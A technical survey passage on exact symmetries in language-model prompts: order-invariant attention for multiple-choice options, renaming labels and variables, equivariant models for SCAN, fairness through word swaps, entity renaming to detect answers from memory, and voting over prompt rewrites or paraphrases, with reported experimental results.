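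4. Block attention between different elements of the same set.

The first two changes turn the prompt into a bag of words, and the third restores the order of words within each option. The fourth is necessary because position numbers alone don't show which words belong together. The sets {"Paris is great", "London is awful"} and {"Paris is awful", "London is great"} contain the same words at the same positions, so a network in which every token attends to every other can't distinguish them. After the fourth change, "great" can attend to "Paris" in the first set but not in the second.

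The proof follows the equations for plain attention. Restarted position numbers move with their tokens, so the input is still PX, and the scores are still PZPᵀ. The only new step is to show that the mask M becomes PMPᵀ. This holds when whole options move, because the move doesn't change which tokens share an option, but it fails for arbitrary shuffles of the tokens. Each layer is then equivariant, and the next-token prediction is invariant.

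Egressy and Stühmer measured the effect of each change by fine-tuning Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, most with four options. They tested every order of the options. The last column of the table counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order.

| Position numbers | What prompt tokens can see | Average accuracy | Correct in every order |
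|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | earlier tokens | 55.2% | 23.7% |
| none | earlier tokens | 35.7% | 14.8% |
| none | all tokens | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| restart for each option | all tokens | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| restart for each option | all except other options | 57.8% | 57.8% |

The model in the second row has no position numbers, but its answers still depend on the order, which confirms that the causal mask carries information about order. The gap between the two columns is much better evidence than the small rise in average accuracy from 55.2% to 57.8%. With 1,172 test questions, each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the models come from a single random seed.

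A preliminary round of training on about 10,000 instruction-following examples helped Set-LLM much more than the ordinary model. Set-LLM then reached 65.0% on ARC-Challenge. The ordinary model averaged 56.3% across orders, and 26.9% when a question counted only if the model got it right in every order. Egressy and Stühmer repeated the comparison with five base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. The ordinary models lost between 3.4 and 31.7 points when an adversary chose the order. Set-LLM beat their average accuracy in 18 of 20 cases. In 16 of 20, it also beat a vote over many orders, which requires running the model once per order.

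These results suggest that exact invariance to order need not reduce accuracy, at least for small models that can be fine-tuned. Users who can reach a model only through a company's interface can't change its mask or position numbers. Each model was also fine-tuned on only one set of questions, although Set-LLM still did better than the ordinary model, with or without fine-tuning, in 10 of 12 tests on the other sets.

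The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. In arithmetic with three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, while adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8 and then 101. Reordering the options changes the order of such additions inside the network, and the rounding errors build up from layer to layer. Egressy and Stühmer trained their models with 16-bit numbers but needed 32-bit numbers at test time, which makes each run slower. With 32 bits, they saw no inconsistencies. Rounding also causes inconsistencies in deployed models that are unrelated to option order.

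### Renaming labels and variables

In a prompt made up of labeled examples, renaming the classes is an exact symmetry, as is reordering the examples. Suppose the prompt assigns some points to class 0 and others to class 1, then ends with a new point to classify. Swapping the names 0 and 1 in every example also swaps them in the correct answer. Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) define these symmetries formally in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*. Reordering the examples is an invariance of the task, and renaming the classes is an equivariance.

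The definition requires that the examples alone determine what the labels mean. If a prompt labels cheerful reviews "negative" and gloomy ones "positive", a reader could follow either the examples or the usual meanings of the words. Exchanging the two words is therefore an exact symmetry only if the instructions state that the examples define the labels.

Lutz and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by giving their network vectors instead of words. They trained small attention-only transformers to classify points from examples in the prompt. They then trained a second version that randomly shuffles each layer's label coordinates, and separately its feature coordinates, before the attention step and restores them afterwards. The shuffle must be redrawn for every run because the weights could absorb a fixed one. Averaged over five training runs, the two versions gave the right class nearly the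 same probabilities, with an R² above 0.98 over 10,000 tasks. The ordinary network had evidently learned to behave almost symmetrically, even though its weights showed little visible structure.

The weights of the second version were regular enough for Lutz and colleagues to read off the procedure they carry out. Let X hold the features of the examples, one row each, and Y their labels. Each layer computes

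A = softmax(αXXᵀ + γYYᵀ)

and then adds a multiple of AX to X and a multiple of AY to Y. Examples with similar features and labels pull each other closer together. Renaming the classes replaces Y with YP, and (YP)(YP)ᵀ = YPPᵀYᵀ = YYᵀ, so A doesn't change and the updated labels are the old ones multiplied by P. The procedure is exactly equivariant to renaming because it uses the labels only to check how well examples match.

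Renaming also occurs in mathematics and programming. In "for every x, x + 0 = x", the letter x is a bound variable, a placeholder whose name has no meaning outside the statement. "For every y, y + 0 = y" means the same thing. Logicians call two expressions alpha-equivalent if they differ only in the names of their bound variables.

Alpha-equivalence is an exact symmetry only if the renaming avoids collisions. Take a program that sets y = 10 and defines f(x) = x + y, so that f(1) = 11. Replacing x with y in the definition gives f(y) = y + y, and now f(1) = 2. The new name has captured a variable that used to refer to something else. Exchanging the two names throughout the program is safe. It gives x = 10 and f(y) = y + x, and f(1) is still 11. Exchanges can also be undone and composed, so the exchanges of a fixed stock of names generate a group, the symmetric group on that stock. (Reordering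 a program's statements is harder to treat this way, because one statement may depend on another.)

The type of answer again determines whether invariance or equivariance applies. A question about the value of f(1) has the same answer after the exchange, while the answer to "which variable does the function add to its input?" changes from y to x. A language model may still respond differently to the two programs, because programmers usually pick names that hint at what a variable does, and a model trained on their code may rely on those hints. Renaming "total_price" to "v7" preserves what the program computes but removes information that could help a reader predict it.

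### Swapping words in a command language

Ordinary words have meanings, so swapping them normally changes the right answer. The swap can still be an exact symmetry if the answer changes by a known rule. The standard test case is SCAN, an artificial language that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018. Its commands translate into sequences of actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP.

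In the "add jump" version of the task, the training examples contain "jump" only as a command on its own, while other verbs appear in many combinations, such as "run twice". The test uses "jump" in longer commands. A person who understands "jump" and "run twice" easily understands "jump twice", but standard networks trained from scratch on the examples fail almost completely.

Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues, in *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language* (2020), proposed that this ability to recombine words is a form of equivariance to a group. For "add jump", the group can have just two elements, the do-nothing element e and a swap g. On the input side, g exchanges the words "jump" and "run". On the output side, it exchanges the actions JUMP and RUN. If a network f has learned that f("run twice") = RUN RUN, equivariance forces

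f("jump twice") = f(g "run twice") = g f("run twice") = g(RUN RUN) = JUMP JUMP.

Gordon and colleagues built recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, that satisfy this condition by construction.

Basu, Sattigeri and colleagues, in *Equi-Tuning* (2023), get the same property from a network that already exists. They look for the equivariant function M_G that stays as close as possible to a pretrained model M, by minimising

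Σ_g ‖M(gx) − M_G(gx)‖²

for each input x. Since M_G is equivariant, we can replace M_G(gx) with g M_G(x). If g preserves lengths, as permutations do, applying g⁻¹ inside each term turns the sum into Σ_g ‖g⁻¹M(gx) − M_G(x)‖². The point with the smallest total squared distance from a set of points is their mean, so the solution is the symmetrized average, (1/|G|) Σ_g g⁻¹M(gx). The derivation adds a reason to use this average, which is that no other equivariant function changes the model less by this measure.

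Averaging alone doesn't solve SCAN. Suppose the original network gives JUMP a probability of 0.2 as the first action for "jump twice", and gives RUN a probability of 0.9 as the first action for "run twice". Averaging gives the correct first action a probability of 0.55 for both commands, which is better for "jump twice" but worse for "run twice". Basu and colleagues therefore fine-tune the averaged network for another 10,000 steps, during which everything it learns about "run" also applies to "jump".

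The experiments used LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network. The "around right" task is like "add jump", except that the swap is between left and right. The figures are average test accuracies over three training runs.

| Network | Training steps | Add jump | Around right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 200,000 | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Equivariant LSTM, after Gordon and colleagues | 200,000 | 98.3% | 89.6% |
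| Equi-tuned LSTM | 10,000 more | 97.9% | 95.7% |

The ordinary LSTM scored about 99% on validation examples, so it had learned the commands it was trained on. It failed only on the new combinations.

The other two networks owe much of their success to the person who chose the group, because that choice builds in the fact being tested, that "jump" behaves exactly like "run". *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) cites a 2023 model by Lake and Baroni that does well on SCAN but instead learns verb equivariance from automatically generated training examples, in which words have different meanings from those in the original grammar.

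A group that acts on the whole vocabulary at once also relates only a limited number of commands. With four verbs and a group of four cyclic shifts, a command has at most four versions, however many verbs it contains. Varying each verb independently would give 4ᵐ versions of a command with m verbs. *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (2022) describes an architecture that can cover exponentially many versions in this way. It separates finding the word an action comes from, which does not depend on the choice of verb, from translating that word, which does.

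Equi-tuning runs the model once for every group element, so large groups require a lot of computation. According to *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks* (2023), this had restricted such methods to small groups. The paper's method handles several groups with less computation and extends SCAN to a group of eight elements, which is still far smaller than the number of ways to permute the words of a natural language.

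### Which words can be exchanged?

*Compositionality as Lexical Symmetry*, by Ekin Akyürek and Jacob Andreas, gives a general condition for safe exchanges. It starts from a lexicon that assigns each symbol x a type τ(x), such as "colour word", and has a relation ε, with ε(x, x′) = 1 if the symbols x and x′ mean the same thing, as the word "yellow" and a yellow patch in a picture do. A task is compositional if the types and the relation are enough to decide whether an example is correct. That is, the correctness of an example x is I(x) = C(τ(x), ε(x)) for some procedure C, which can be any procedure and need not be known.

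Now let f be a map that replaces each symbol with another of the same type and preserves all the relations of equivalence. Then

I(f(x)) = C(τ(f(x)), ε(f(x))) = C(τ(x), ε(x)) = I(x),

so f turns correct examples into correct examples.

Suppose a picture shows one yellow and one green object, and the question "How many green objects are there?" has the answer 1. If we swap yellow and green in both the picture and the question, the answer is still 1. If we instead replace green with yellow in both, without changing yellow to green, both objects become yellow and the question becomes "How many yellow objects are there?" The correct answer is now 2, but the example is still labelled 1. One-way replacement fails here much as it did with variables, because it merges two things that must stay distinct.

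If each symbol has its own type, every task is trivially compositional. The only permitted map then changes nothing, so the theorem gives no new examples. When more words share a type, the theorem gives more examples, but the assumption that those words are interchangeable is more likely to fail. For example, "green" and "yellow" are interchangeable in questions about coloured blocks but not in "green with envy".

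Akyürek and Andreas build the lexicon automatically. Their program pairs words with symbols that often occur alongside them, and puts two words in the same type if they ever appear in the same context. It then adds the swapped examples to the training data of ordinary networks. Networks trained this way got the best results at the time on CLEVR-CoGenT, a test with questions about pictures that contain new combinations of shapes and colours. They also did about as well as specialised architectures on COGS, a test of translating sentences into logical formulas. The guarantee depends on how accurate the automatic lexicon is, and the method exchanges single symbols, so it can't produce examples longer than those already in the data.

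Basu and colleagues use word swaps for a different purpose, to define fairness. They list pairs such as "man" and "woman", "he" and "she", and "king" and "queen", and let g exchange the words in each pair. Words outside the list are neutral and stay the same. A language model is fair in their sense if

P(gX₂ | gX₁) = P(X₂ | X₁)

for every context X₁ and continuation X₂. The probability of "dad" after "he is a" has to equal the probability of "mom" after "she is a". If the context contains only neutral words, then gX₁ = X₁, and the condition requires "he" and "she" to be equally likely after a sentence about a nurse.

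The formula is the equivariance condition for language models, but here it is a standard for how a model ought to behave, not a proven fact about how the right continuation changes. People can disagree with it. For instance, if "pregnant" counts as neutral, the condition requires it to be equally likely after "he is" and "she is". Basu and colleagues also define a relaxed version with a third list, for words exempt from the condition. This version is easier to use but gives no guarantee about whole sentences.

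"Her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", so no word-by-word swap of gendered words can be both correct in every sentence and its own inverse.

Basu and colleagues applied the average to a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, without fine-tuning, and found that it predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. For each demographic group, they generated 500 continuations of prompts such as "The woman was known for" and used a separate classifier to rate how much respect the text showed. Averaging reduced the differences in these ratings between men and women, Black and white people, and gay and straight people.

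Small differences in the ratings remained even though the averaged model is exactly equivariant. With the same random seed, the model produces texts that are identical apart from the swapped words, so any difference in their ratings must come from the classifier. An equivariant model can therefore reveal asymmetry in the classifier used to evaluate it. In one case, the classifier rated the same sentence differently depending on whether it contained "gay" or "straight".

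### Renaming people and places to test an answer

Exact renaming can also help detect when a model answers from memory instead of from the documents it was given. A model asked who runs a well-known company may name someone it remembers from training, even if the documents don't mention that person. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by changing the names in the question and the documents. An answer that comes from the documents should change to match the new names.

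Their procedure, published in August 2026, runs as follows:

1. A standard program finds the names of people, organisations and places, along with dates, and replaces each with a placeholder such as "Person_1".
2. A second program fills the placeholders with invented names of the same type. "Los Angeles" might become "Valdecor". Different names get different replacements, so the change can be undone. Dates move by up to ten years.
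3. The language model answers the original question and three renamed versions.
4. The program translates the three answers back to the original names, and another language model judges whether each agrees with the original answer.
5. The system gives the original answer if at least two of the three agree. Otherwise it abstains.

In one example, the question is "What was found in Los Angeles?" The passage discusses a mammoth fossil and says visitors to the city can see a mammoth's remains, but it doesn't say where the remains were found. The model answered "mammoth fossil" to the original question but reported no answer for all three renamed versions, so the system abstained.

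Nguyen and colleagues tested three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, on four collections of questions with documents. In HotpotQA, the model must combine two relevant passages out of ten. MIRAGE collects general-knowledge questions. The version of FaithEval used here contains only questions that the documents don't answer. In FEVER, the model must judge whether documents support a claim, refute it or do neither. The table gives GPT-5.1's results with three rival approaches. Self-Consistency checks whether repeated answers to the same prompt agree, and Sufficient Context scores whether the documents contain enough information.

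| Method | Correct, HotpotQA | Correct, FEVER | Abstained, MIRAGE | Abstained, FaithEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 93.2% | 62.6% | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| Self-Consistency | 92.8% | 58.7% | 1.8% | 16.4% |
| Sufficient Context | 78.2% | 52.1% | 49.6% | 70.7% |
| Twin Worlds | 93.9% | 65.5% | 0.5% | 70.1% |

Twin Worlds abstained on 70.1% of the questions that had no answer in the documents, but on only 0.5% of the MIRAGE questions (last two columns). Sufficient Context abstained on about as many of the unanswerable questions, but also on nearly half of the MIRAGE questions.

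The small gain on HotpotQA, from 93.2% to 93.9%, means less. The method can only keep or withhold an answer, and it withheld 0.3% of them, so it can't have caused the whole gain. The rest must come from another difference between the two set-ups or from chance.

Nguyen and colleagues also assembled 200 unanswerable questions on which both Self-Consistency and Sufficient Context favoured answering. Twin Worlds abstained on 71% of them. Those two methods abstained on only 9% and 11%, largely because the questions were chosen this way. The fairer comparison is with the best of the other methods, which was not used to select the questions and abstained on 31%.

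Further experiments support the memory explanation. With GPT-5.1, answers followed the invented names 80.4% of the time when the documents supported the answer and 21.5% when they didn't. With real names as replacements, the figures were 68.7% and 47.5%, presumably because the model also has memories associated with those names. Rewording the mentions of people and places without changing who or what they referred to gave 81.1% and 80.0%, which are too close to tell the two cases apart. A model that answers from memory can pass this test because the reworded mentions still trigger the same memory.

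Whether the renaming is an exact symmetry depends on the task. When the model only has to report what the documents support, the names are placeholders, much like bound variables. But a true answer may require knowing something about the real Los Angeles, such as which state it is in, and no document about Valdecor will help with that. In such cases the system may withhold a correct and reasonable answer.

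The programs that carry out the renaming also make mistakes. The name finder missed a name in 4.3% of cases and got a type wrong in 1.8%. It leaves event names unchanged, so a passage about the end of the Second World War could be given a year that contradicts the event. Human raters nevertheless gave the renamed passages an average of 4.61 out of 5 for preserving the relationships in the originals. The whole procedure processes about four times as much text as a single answer and took 3.8 seconds per question with GPT-5.1, versus 1.6 for direct prompting.

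## Averaging answers over rewrites of the prompt

Someone who can't retrain a model or change its mask can still ask it several versions of a question and combine the answers. Using every version is practical for three answer options, but not for a graph of 20 numbered nodes, which can be renumbered in 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. Tahmasebi and Weber study test-time symmetrization, which takes a vote among the model's answers to a small random sample of rewrites. They ask how many rewrites are enough, and whether asking one version repeatedly would work better for the same effort.

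### Resampling and rewriting

One can get varied answers from a fixed model by resampling, which draws several answers to the same prompt, or by rewriting the prompt. Self-consistency, a standard way to improve accuracy, takes a majority vote over resampled answers. Test-time symmetrization draws m random rewrites, samples r answers to each, translates letters or names back where necessary, and takes a majority vote over all m × r answers. With m = 1 it reduces to self-consistency, so one can compare the two methods at the same number of runs.

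Tahmasebi and Weber prove that resampling can't, in general, replace rewriting. For example, two models might answer the planet question identically when the options are in the order the user typed, giving each planet a probability of 1/3. In the other five orders, one model might always answer Mercury and the other always Mars. Averaging over all six orders would then give Mercury a probability of 0.89 for the first model and Mars a probability of 0.89 for the second.

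Suppose you can sample answers only to the typed order, and must then name the planet that the full average favours. Your samples have the same distribution under both models, so if your rule names Mercury with probability q for one model, it does so for the other too, and it names Mars with probability at most 1 − q. If the two models are equally likely, your chance of success is at most (q + 1 − q)/2 = 1/2, however many answers you draw.

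The theorem describes a worst case. It concerns the answer the full average would give, which may not be the right answer. A real model's answers to one order usually partly predict its answers to the others, so experiments are needed to measure how much resampling misses.

### How many rewrites are enough?

Let F(h) be the model's list of answer probabilities when the user starts from form h of the prompt, and let F̄ be the average over the whole group. Draw a set S of rewrites independently at random, and let A_S F(h) be the average of F(sh) over the rewrites s in S. Write ‖·‖ for the root mean square over all starting forms h. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

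‖A_S F − F̄‖ ≤ (8/3) √(ln(|G|/δ) / |S|) · ‖F − F̄‖.

The last factor measures how much the answers vary with the form of the prompt before averaging. The rest of the right-hand side bounds the relative error, which is the fraction of that variation that remains after averaging.

For the 20-node graph and 95% confidence, |G| = 20! and δ = 0.05, so ln(|G|/δ) is about 45.3. A relative error of 0.5 therefore requires

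|S| = (8/3)² × 45.3 / 0.5² ≈ 1,290

rewrites. This is a minute fraction of 20!, but far more runs than most users would pay for.

In practice, about four rewrites seem to be enough. Tahmasebi and Weber had a model give single-token answers to questions about graphs, and they read the token probabilities directly. For graphs of 8 to 32 nodes, the relative error with |S| rewrites was between 0.9/√|S| and 1.1/√|S|, or about 0.5 with four rewrites.

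The gap exists because the theorem guarantees more than most users need. For one fixed model and prompt, the terms F(sh) are independent draws from the same orbit, so averaging |S| of them divides the variance by |S|, however large the group is. The logarithm appears because the theorem covers every model, prompt and decoding rule at once, including ones that somebody chooses after seeing S. The measurements agree with the ordinary 1/√|S| rule, but they don't test the logarithm, because the error didn't grow with the group.

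For some groups G, averaging must use at least log₂|G| rewrites to reduce every model's dependence on the prompt's form. Suppose a prompt contains three comparisons, each of which can be written as "A is taller than B" or "B is shorter than A", giving 2³ = 8 forms. Let S contain two rewrites, one that flips comparisons 1 and 2, and one that flips comparisons 2 and 3. A model might answer "yes" if an even number of comparisons use "shorter" and "no" otherwise. Neither rewrite changes whether that number is even, so averaging over S doesn't make the model any less dependent on the form. With n comparisons, |G| = 2ⁿ, and every set of fewer than n rewrites fails in this way for some model.

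Exact symmetry takes many more runs than approximate symmetry. In *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, exact symmetry takes a number of runs proportional to |G| if the same weighted average has to work for every input.

The bound also does not guarantee a small error on any individual prompt, because it limits only the mean squared error over starting forms. Suppose the probability of the right answer has a root-mean-square deviation of 0.2 from its full average, and averaging over S reduces this to 0.1. The mean squared error is then 0.01, which could come from an error of 0.5 on 4% of the starting forms (about 10¹⁷ forms for a 20-node graph) and no error on the rest. Two users who number the same graph differently can therefore still get different answers. The 2025 paper also defines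 a stronger approximate symmetry that must hold for every rewrite, not just a typical one, but it is still an average over inputs.

### Results at equal numbers of runs

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, prompted to reason step by step. Each prompt listed the edges of a random graph and asked one of seven questions, such as how many edges the graph has, how many edges meet at a given node, or whether the graph contains a cycle (a closed loop of edges). The rewrites renumbered the nodes and shuffled the list of edges, which doesn't change the right answer to any of these questions.

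Counting edges only requires counting the items in the list, but on graphs with 24 nodes a single run of the model was right 39% of the time. A vote over 64 samples of one prompt reached 89% and had levelled off, while a vote over 64 rewrites reached 99.5%. With 16 runs each, rewriting scored 100% and resampling 83%. The gain on this task was smaller in the main comparison, which covered four models and used 16 runs per question. Rewriting scored 92% there and resampling 81%. The table shows some of the results.

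| Model | Nodes | Question | One run | 16 samples of one prompt | 16 rewrites | Gain from rewriting, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24 | number of edges | 42% | 81% | 92% | +10.8 (3.8 to 18.4) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24 | edges at a node | 44% | 40% | 38% | −2.2 (−8.0 to 3.4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | number of edges | 28% | 60% | 70% | +10.0 (2.3 to 18.3) |
| Phi-4-mini | 16 | number of edges | 71% | 89% | 99% | +9.7 (5.5 to 14.0) |
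| Qwen2.5-14B | 16 | number of edges | 63% | 71% | 69% | −1.9 (−7.5 to 3.8) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16 | edges at a node | 83% | 85% | 94% | +9.0 (2.1 to 17.1) |

Rewriting was significantly better than resampling in 24 of 98 combinations of model, question and graph size, and significantly worse in three. Gains as large as those in the table were unusual. The mean gain was 2.1 points in the 60 combinations where the model was right more than 40% of the time and its answer to most questions depended on the form, and zero in the other 38.

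Most of the benefit came from the first few rewrites. With 16 samples in total, Qwen2.5-7B counted edges in 24-node graphs with 82% accuracy when all the samples used one prompt, 91% when they were split evenly across four rewrites, and 93% when each used a different rewrite.

A second task asked who is the tallest of k people, given k − 1 comparisons between people next to each other in height order. The rewrites shuffled the comparisons and switched some between "taller than" and "shorter than". With 11 people, the prompt can be written in 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, ways. A single run was right 51% of the time, while averaging over 16 samples of one prompt gave 79% and averaging over 16 rewrites gave 99%. But when the question asked for someone in the middle of the order, such as the fourth tallest, resampling scored 33% and rewriting 32%. Across all variants of the task, rewriting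 did significantly better in 13 of 27 comparisons between the two methods, and resampling in none.

On 500 multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a single run with the options in their original order scored 91.8%. Voting over 16 orderings, with each letter mapped back to its original option, scored 94.6%. Voting over the raw letters scored 24.4%, about the same as guessing, because shuffling spreads the right option evenly over A, B, C and D. This experiment is weaker evidence that rewriting beats resampling, because it collected only three answers per ordering. The vote over answers from the original order, which scored 92.2%, therefore had far fewer answers than the vote over 16 orderings.

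Averaging over rewrites made little difference when the answers varied little to begin with. When Qwen2.5-7B classified film reviews using labelled examples in the prompt, reordering the examples changed its answer on only 6–8% of reviews, and voting across orders changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### Biases shared by every rewrite

For the 24-node graphs, a randomly chosen form led to the right edge count 38% of the time, but a vote over 16 forms was right 92% of the time. The vote can succeed even when most forms fail, because the wrong counts vary. If seven forms give the correct count of 41 and the other nine give different wrong counts, 41 wins. Only 6% of the graphs were solved in all 16 forms, but 93% were solved in at least one, so the vote did almost as well as choosing the best of the 16 forms for each graph. Searching for the best form directly would be hard,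 since if only one form is good, finding it could take on the order of |G| random tries.

Yes-or-no questions are less forgiving, because every wrong vote is for the same answer. Tahmasebi and Weber bound the error rate of the vote by a sum of three terms:

R_S ≤ R_G + P(Δ ≤ t) + (128/9t²) · (ln(|G|/δ)/|S|) · E‖F − F̄‖².

Here R_S is the error rate when voting over the rewrites in S, and R_G is the error rate when averaging over the whole group. Δ is the gap between the two highest averaged probabilities, and t is any positive threshold. The middle term counts questions whose top two answers are so close that a small error in the average could change which one wins. The last term comes from using a sample of rewrites instead of all of them, and is the only term that shrinks as |S| grows.

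The formula shows where the error comes from, but it doesn't usefully predict the size of the error for a realistic number of rewrites. For the 20-node graph with t = 0.5 and a mean squared variation of 0.04, the last term is about 103/|S|. With 16 rewrites it is 6.4, which is useless as a limit on an error rate because an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take about 2,060 rewrites.

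R_G explains the worst results in the experiments. On eight-node graphs without a cycle, Qwen2.5-7B tended to answer that there was a cycle however the nodes were numbered, and did so for 62% of forms. Voting lowered accuracy on all the cycle questions from 76% for a single run to 69% with 16 samples of one prompt and 65% with 16 rewrites. The only three significant losses among the 98 combinations were on this question at this size, in three different models, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

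Averaging can remove only the errors that differ between forms of the prompt. If a model gives the wrong answer with probability 0.62 on every form, a majority vote over three independent answers is wrong 68% of the time, and a vote over 15 is wrong 83% of the time. In this case, adding more answers makes the vote more consistent but less accurate.

Resampling has the same problem. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) points out that a vote over samples converges on the model's most common answer, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of questions whose most common answer is right, a limit the paper calls the modal ceiling. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that, for small models, voting over 64 samples lowered expected accuracy on most of a set of hard science questions. In *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025), accuracy on olympiad mathematics fell as the vote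 grew beyond 15 samples, and on one problem a single wrong answer increasingly dominated the vote.

Rewriting the prompt changes the modal ceiling but doesn't remove it. The ceiling becomes the share of questions on which the most common answer across all forms of the prompt is right. This was higher than the ceiling for a single form when Qwen2.5-7B counted edges, and apparently lower when it looked for cycles in small graphs.

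### Voting over paraphrases

Most prompts have no known group of exact rewrites, but a language model can paraphrase them instead. Tahmasebi and Weber tested this by asking Phi-4-mini for 24 rewordings of each graph description while keeping the question unchanged. They then had a model extract the list of edges from each rewording and kept only the rewordings that gave exactly the original graph. For graphs with 12 nodes, 88% of the rewordings passed. For graphs with 24 nodes, the pass rate is 67% in the main text but 58% (14 out of 24) in the appendix.

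In edge counting on 12-node graphs, resampling one of the rewordings that passed gave 89% accuracy, and voting over them gave 99%. On 24-node graphs, voting raised accuracy from 68% to 74%, a gain small enough to be chance. On the same graphs, averaging over all the available paraphrases gave 87%, and averaging over exact rewrites gave 100%. When Qwen2.5-7B paraphrased its own prompts, many of the rewordings were near-duplicates, and voting over them gained only 0.7 points.

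These results are probably better than an ordinary user would get, because the researchers knew the true graph and could discard faulty paraphrases. Without such a check, some of the votes would be answers to a different question. Paraphrases also don't come from a group, so there is no fixed orbit to average over, and even an average over infinitely many paraphrases can depend on the user's original wording.

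Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, tested unfiltered paraphrases on 400 questions from each of six ordinary benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics, images and film reviews. They mainly used Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model released in 2025, which wrote its own paraphrases. The table compares voting over paraphrases with voting over repeated samples from one prompt and over copies of the prompt with random typing errors. The last column shows how often the answers to a question were not all the same.

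| What varied | Gain over one call, in points (95% interval) | Questions with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling only | +0.9 (0.0 to 1.8) | 22.8% |
| Spelling | +1.3 (0.3 to 2.2) | 37.8% |
| Wording | +1.8 (0.9 to 2.7) | 27.4% |

Paraphrasing beat resampling on five of the six collections, but only by about 0.9 points on average. Typing errors produced the most disagreement but a smaller gain than paraphrases, which suggests that variety helps only if the changed prompts still tend to produce the right answer.

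The two methods used slightly different amounts of compute. Kozodoi and colleagues let each method use two, four or six answers, whichever number did best on separate questions from the same collection. Paraphrasing used 4.3 answers on average and resampling used 4.7, but paraphrasing also needs a call to write the paraphrases, which brings its total to 5.3 calls. They still found that paraphrasing gained about 1.5 times as much accuracy per dollar as resampling. On one mathematics collection, resampling nearly matched paraphrasing once it used ten answers.

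Stronger models gained less from paraphrase voting. On a multilingual set of exam questions, it added 2.75 points for Haiku, 2.0 for the larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.25 for the largest model, Claude 4.5 Opus. Opus was right 88.25% of the time with a single call, more often than Sonnet was with voting. A user who can afford a better model will probably gain more by switching to it than by voting.

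Other experiments are less favourable to changing the prompt. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (Lin, Ji et al., 2026) compared several methods on seven mathematics benchmarks, with at most six runs per problem. A method that used one run for a paraphrase and five for answers scored below a plain vote over six samples for two models (67.4% against 68.9%, and 66.6% against 68.0%), and slightly above it for a third (66.5% against 66.2%). With only one paraphrase, this method had little variety to average over. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving each voter a different strategy, such as "work backwards", didn't help in a mathematics competition, although such prompts add advice instead of rewording the question.

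Lin and colleagues also found that voting was more accurate than solving a rewritten problem when at least five of six sampled answers agreed, and less accurate when fewer did. They built a system that samples two answers and stops if they match. If they don't, it samples two more, and if the second pair also disagrees, it rewrites the problem and solves the new version once. This scored between 3 and 7 points higher than the vote over six samples, using about half as many tokens. But the system rewrites the problem to simplify it, so the gain comes from better wording rather than from averaging over wordings, and the final answer can still depend on how the user phrased the question.

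## Whether meaning-preserving rewrites form a group

Rewrites easily meet two of the four group conditions. Leaving a text unchanged preserves its meaning, so there is an identity, and applying rewrites one after another is always associative. The other two conditions are in doubt. Closure requires that two meaning-preserving rewrites in a row also preserve meaning, and the inverse condition requires that each rewrite have a meaning-preserving rewrite that undoes it.

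Computer programs are the best place to start, because "same meaning" can be defined exactly for them. Two programs mean the same if they give the same output for every input. Philosophers dispute whether two different wordings in ordinary language ever mean exactly the same thing.

### Reordering three statements

Suppose a program has three statements: a is "x = 2", b is "y = x + 1", and c is "z = 4". Statement b uses the value of x that a sets, so b must come after a, while c can go anywhere. Three of the six possible orders are therefore valid: abc, acb and cab.

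Let "rotate" move the last statement to the front, and let "swap" exchange the last two statements. Each is safe for abc, since rotating gives cab and swapping gives acb. But rotating and then swapping gives cba, which computes y before x has a value, so the reorderings that are safe for abc are not closed under composition. Their inverses are not always safe either. Undoing a rotation moves the first statement to the end, which turns abc into the invalid order bca.

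Closure fails because whether a reordering is safe depends on the program. Swapping the last two statements is safe for abc but not for cab. If we admit only rewrites that preserve the meaning of every program, closure is automatic, but the only reordering by position left is the one that changes nothing. Any other reordering reverses some pair of statements, and in some program the later statement of that pair depends on the earlier one.

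It is always possible to force a group by brute listing. Let h turn abc into acb, acb into cab, and cab into abc, and let it leave every other program alone. Then h is invertible and preserves the meaning of every program. More generally, all the invertible maps that send each program to an equivalent one form a group, and its orbits are exactly the sets of equivalent programs. But this group is a lookup table, and to write it down we would already need to know which programs are equivalent. The GDL Book's swap of two images with the same label has the same defect. The useful question is whether simple rules, which anyone can apply without first working out what a text means, form a group. (Another repair is to record which program each move starts from, which gives a groupoid instead of a group.)

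The eight rotations and reflections of a Sudoku board form a group. Each one keeps boxes together and either preserves rows and columns or exchanges them, so it works on every puzzle, and the solution moves with the board. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Equivariance in Diffusion Language Models*, used this group to test whether models solve a puzzle in all eight views. The result doesn't depend on which view the experimenter starts from. Their rewrites of code and mathematics problems didn't form a closed group, so they compared each problem with checked rewrites, one pair at a time. A result for one pair doesn't apply to other rewrites of the same problem.

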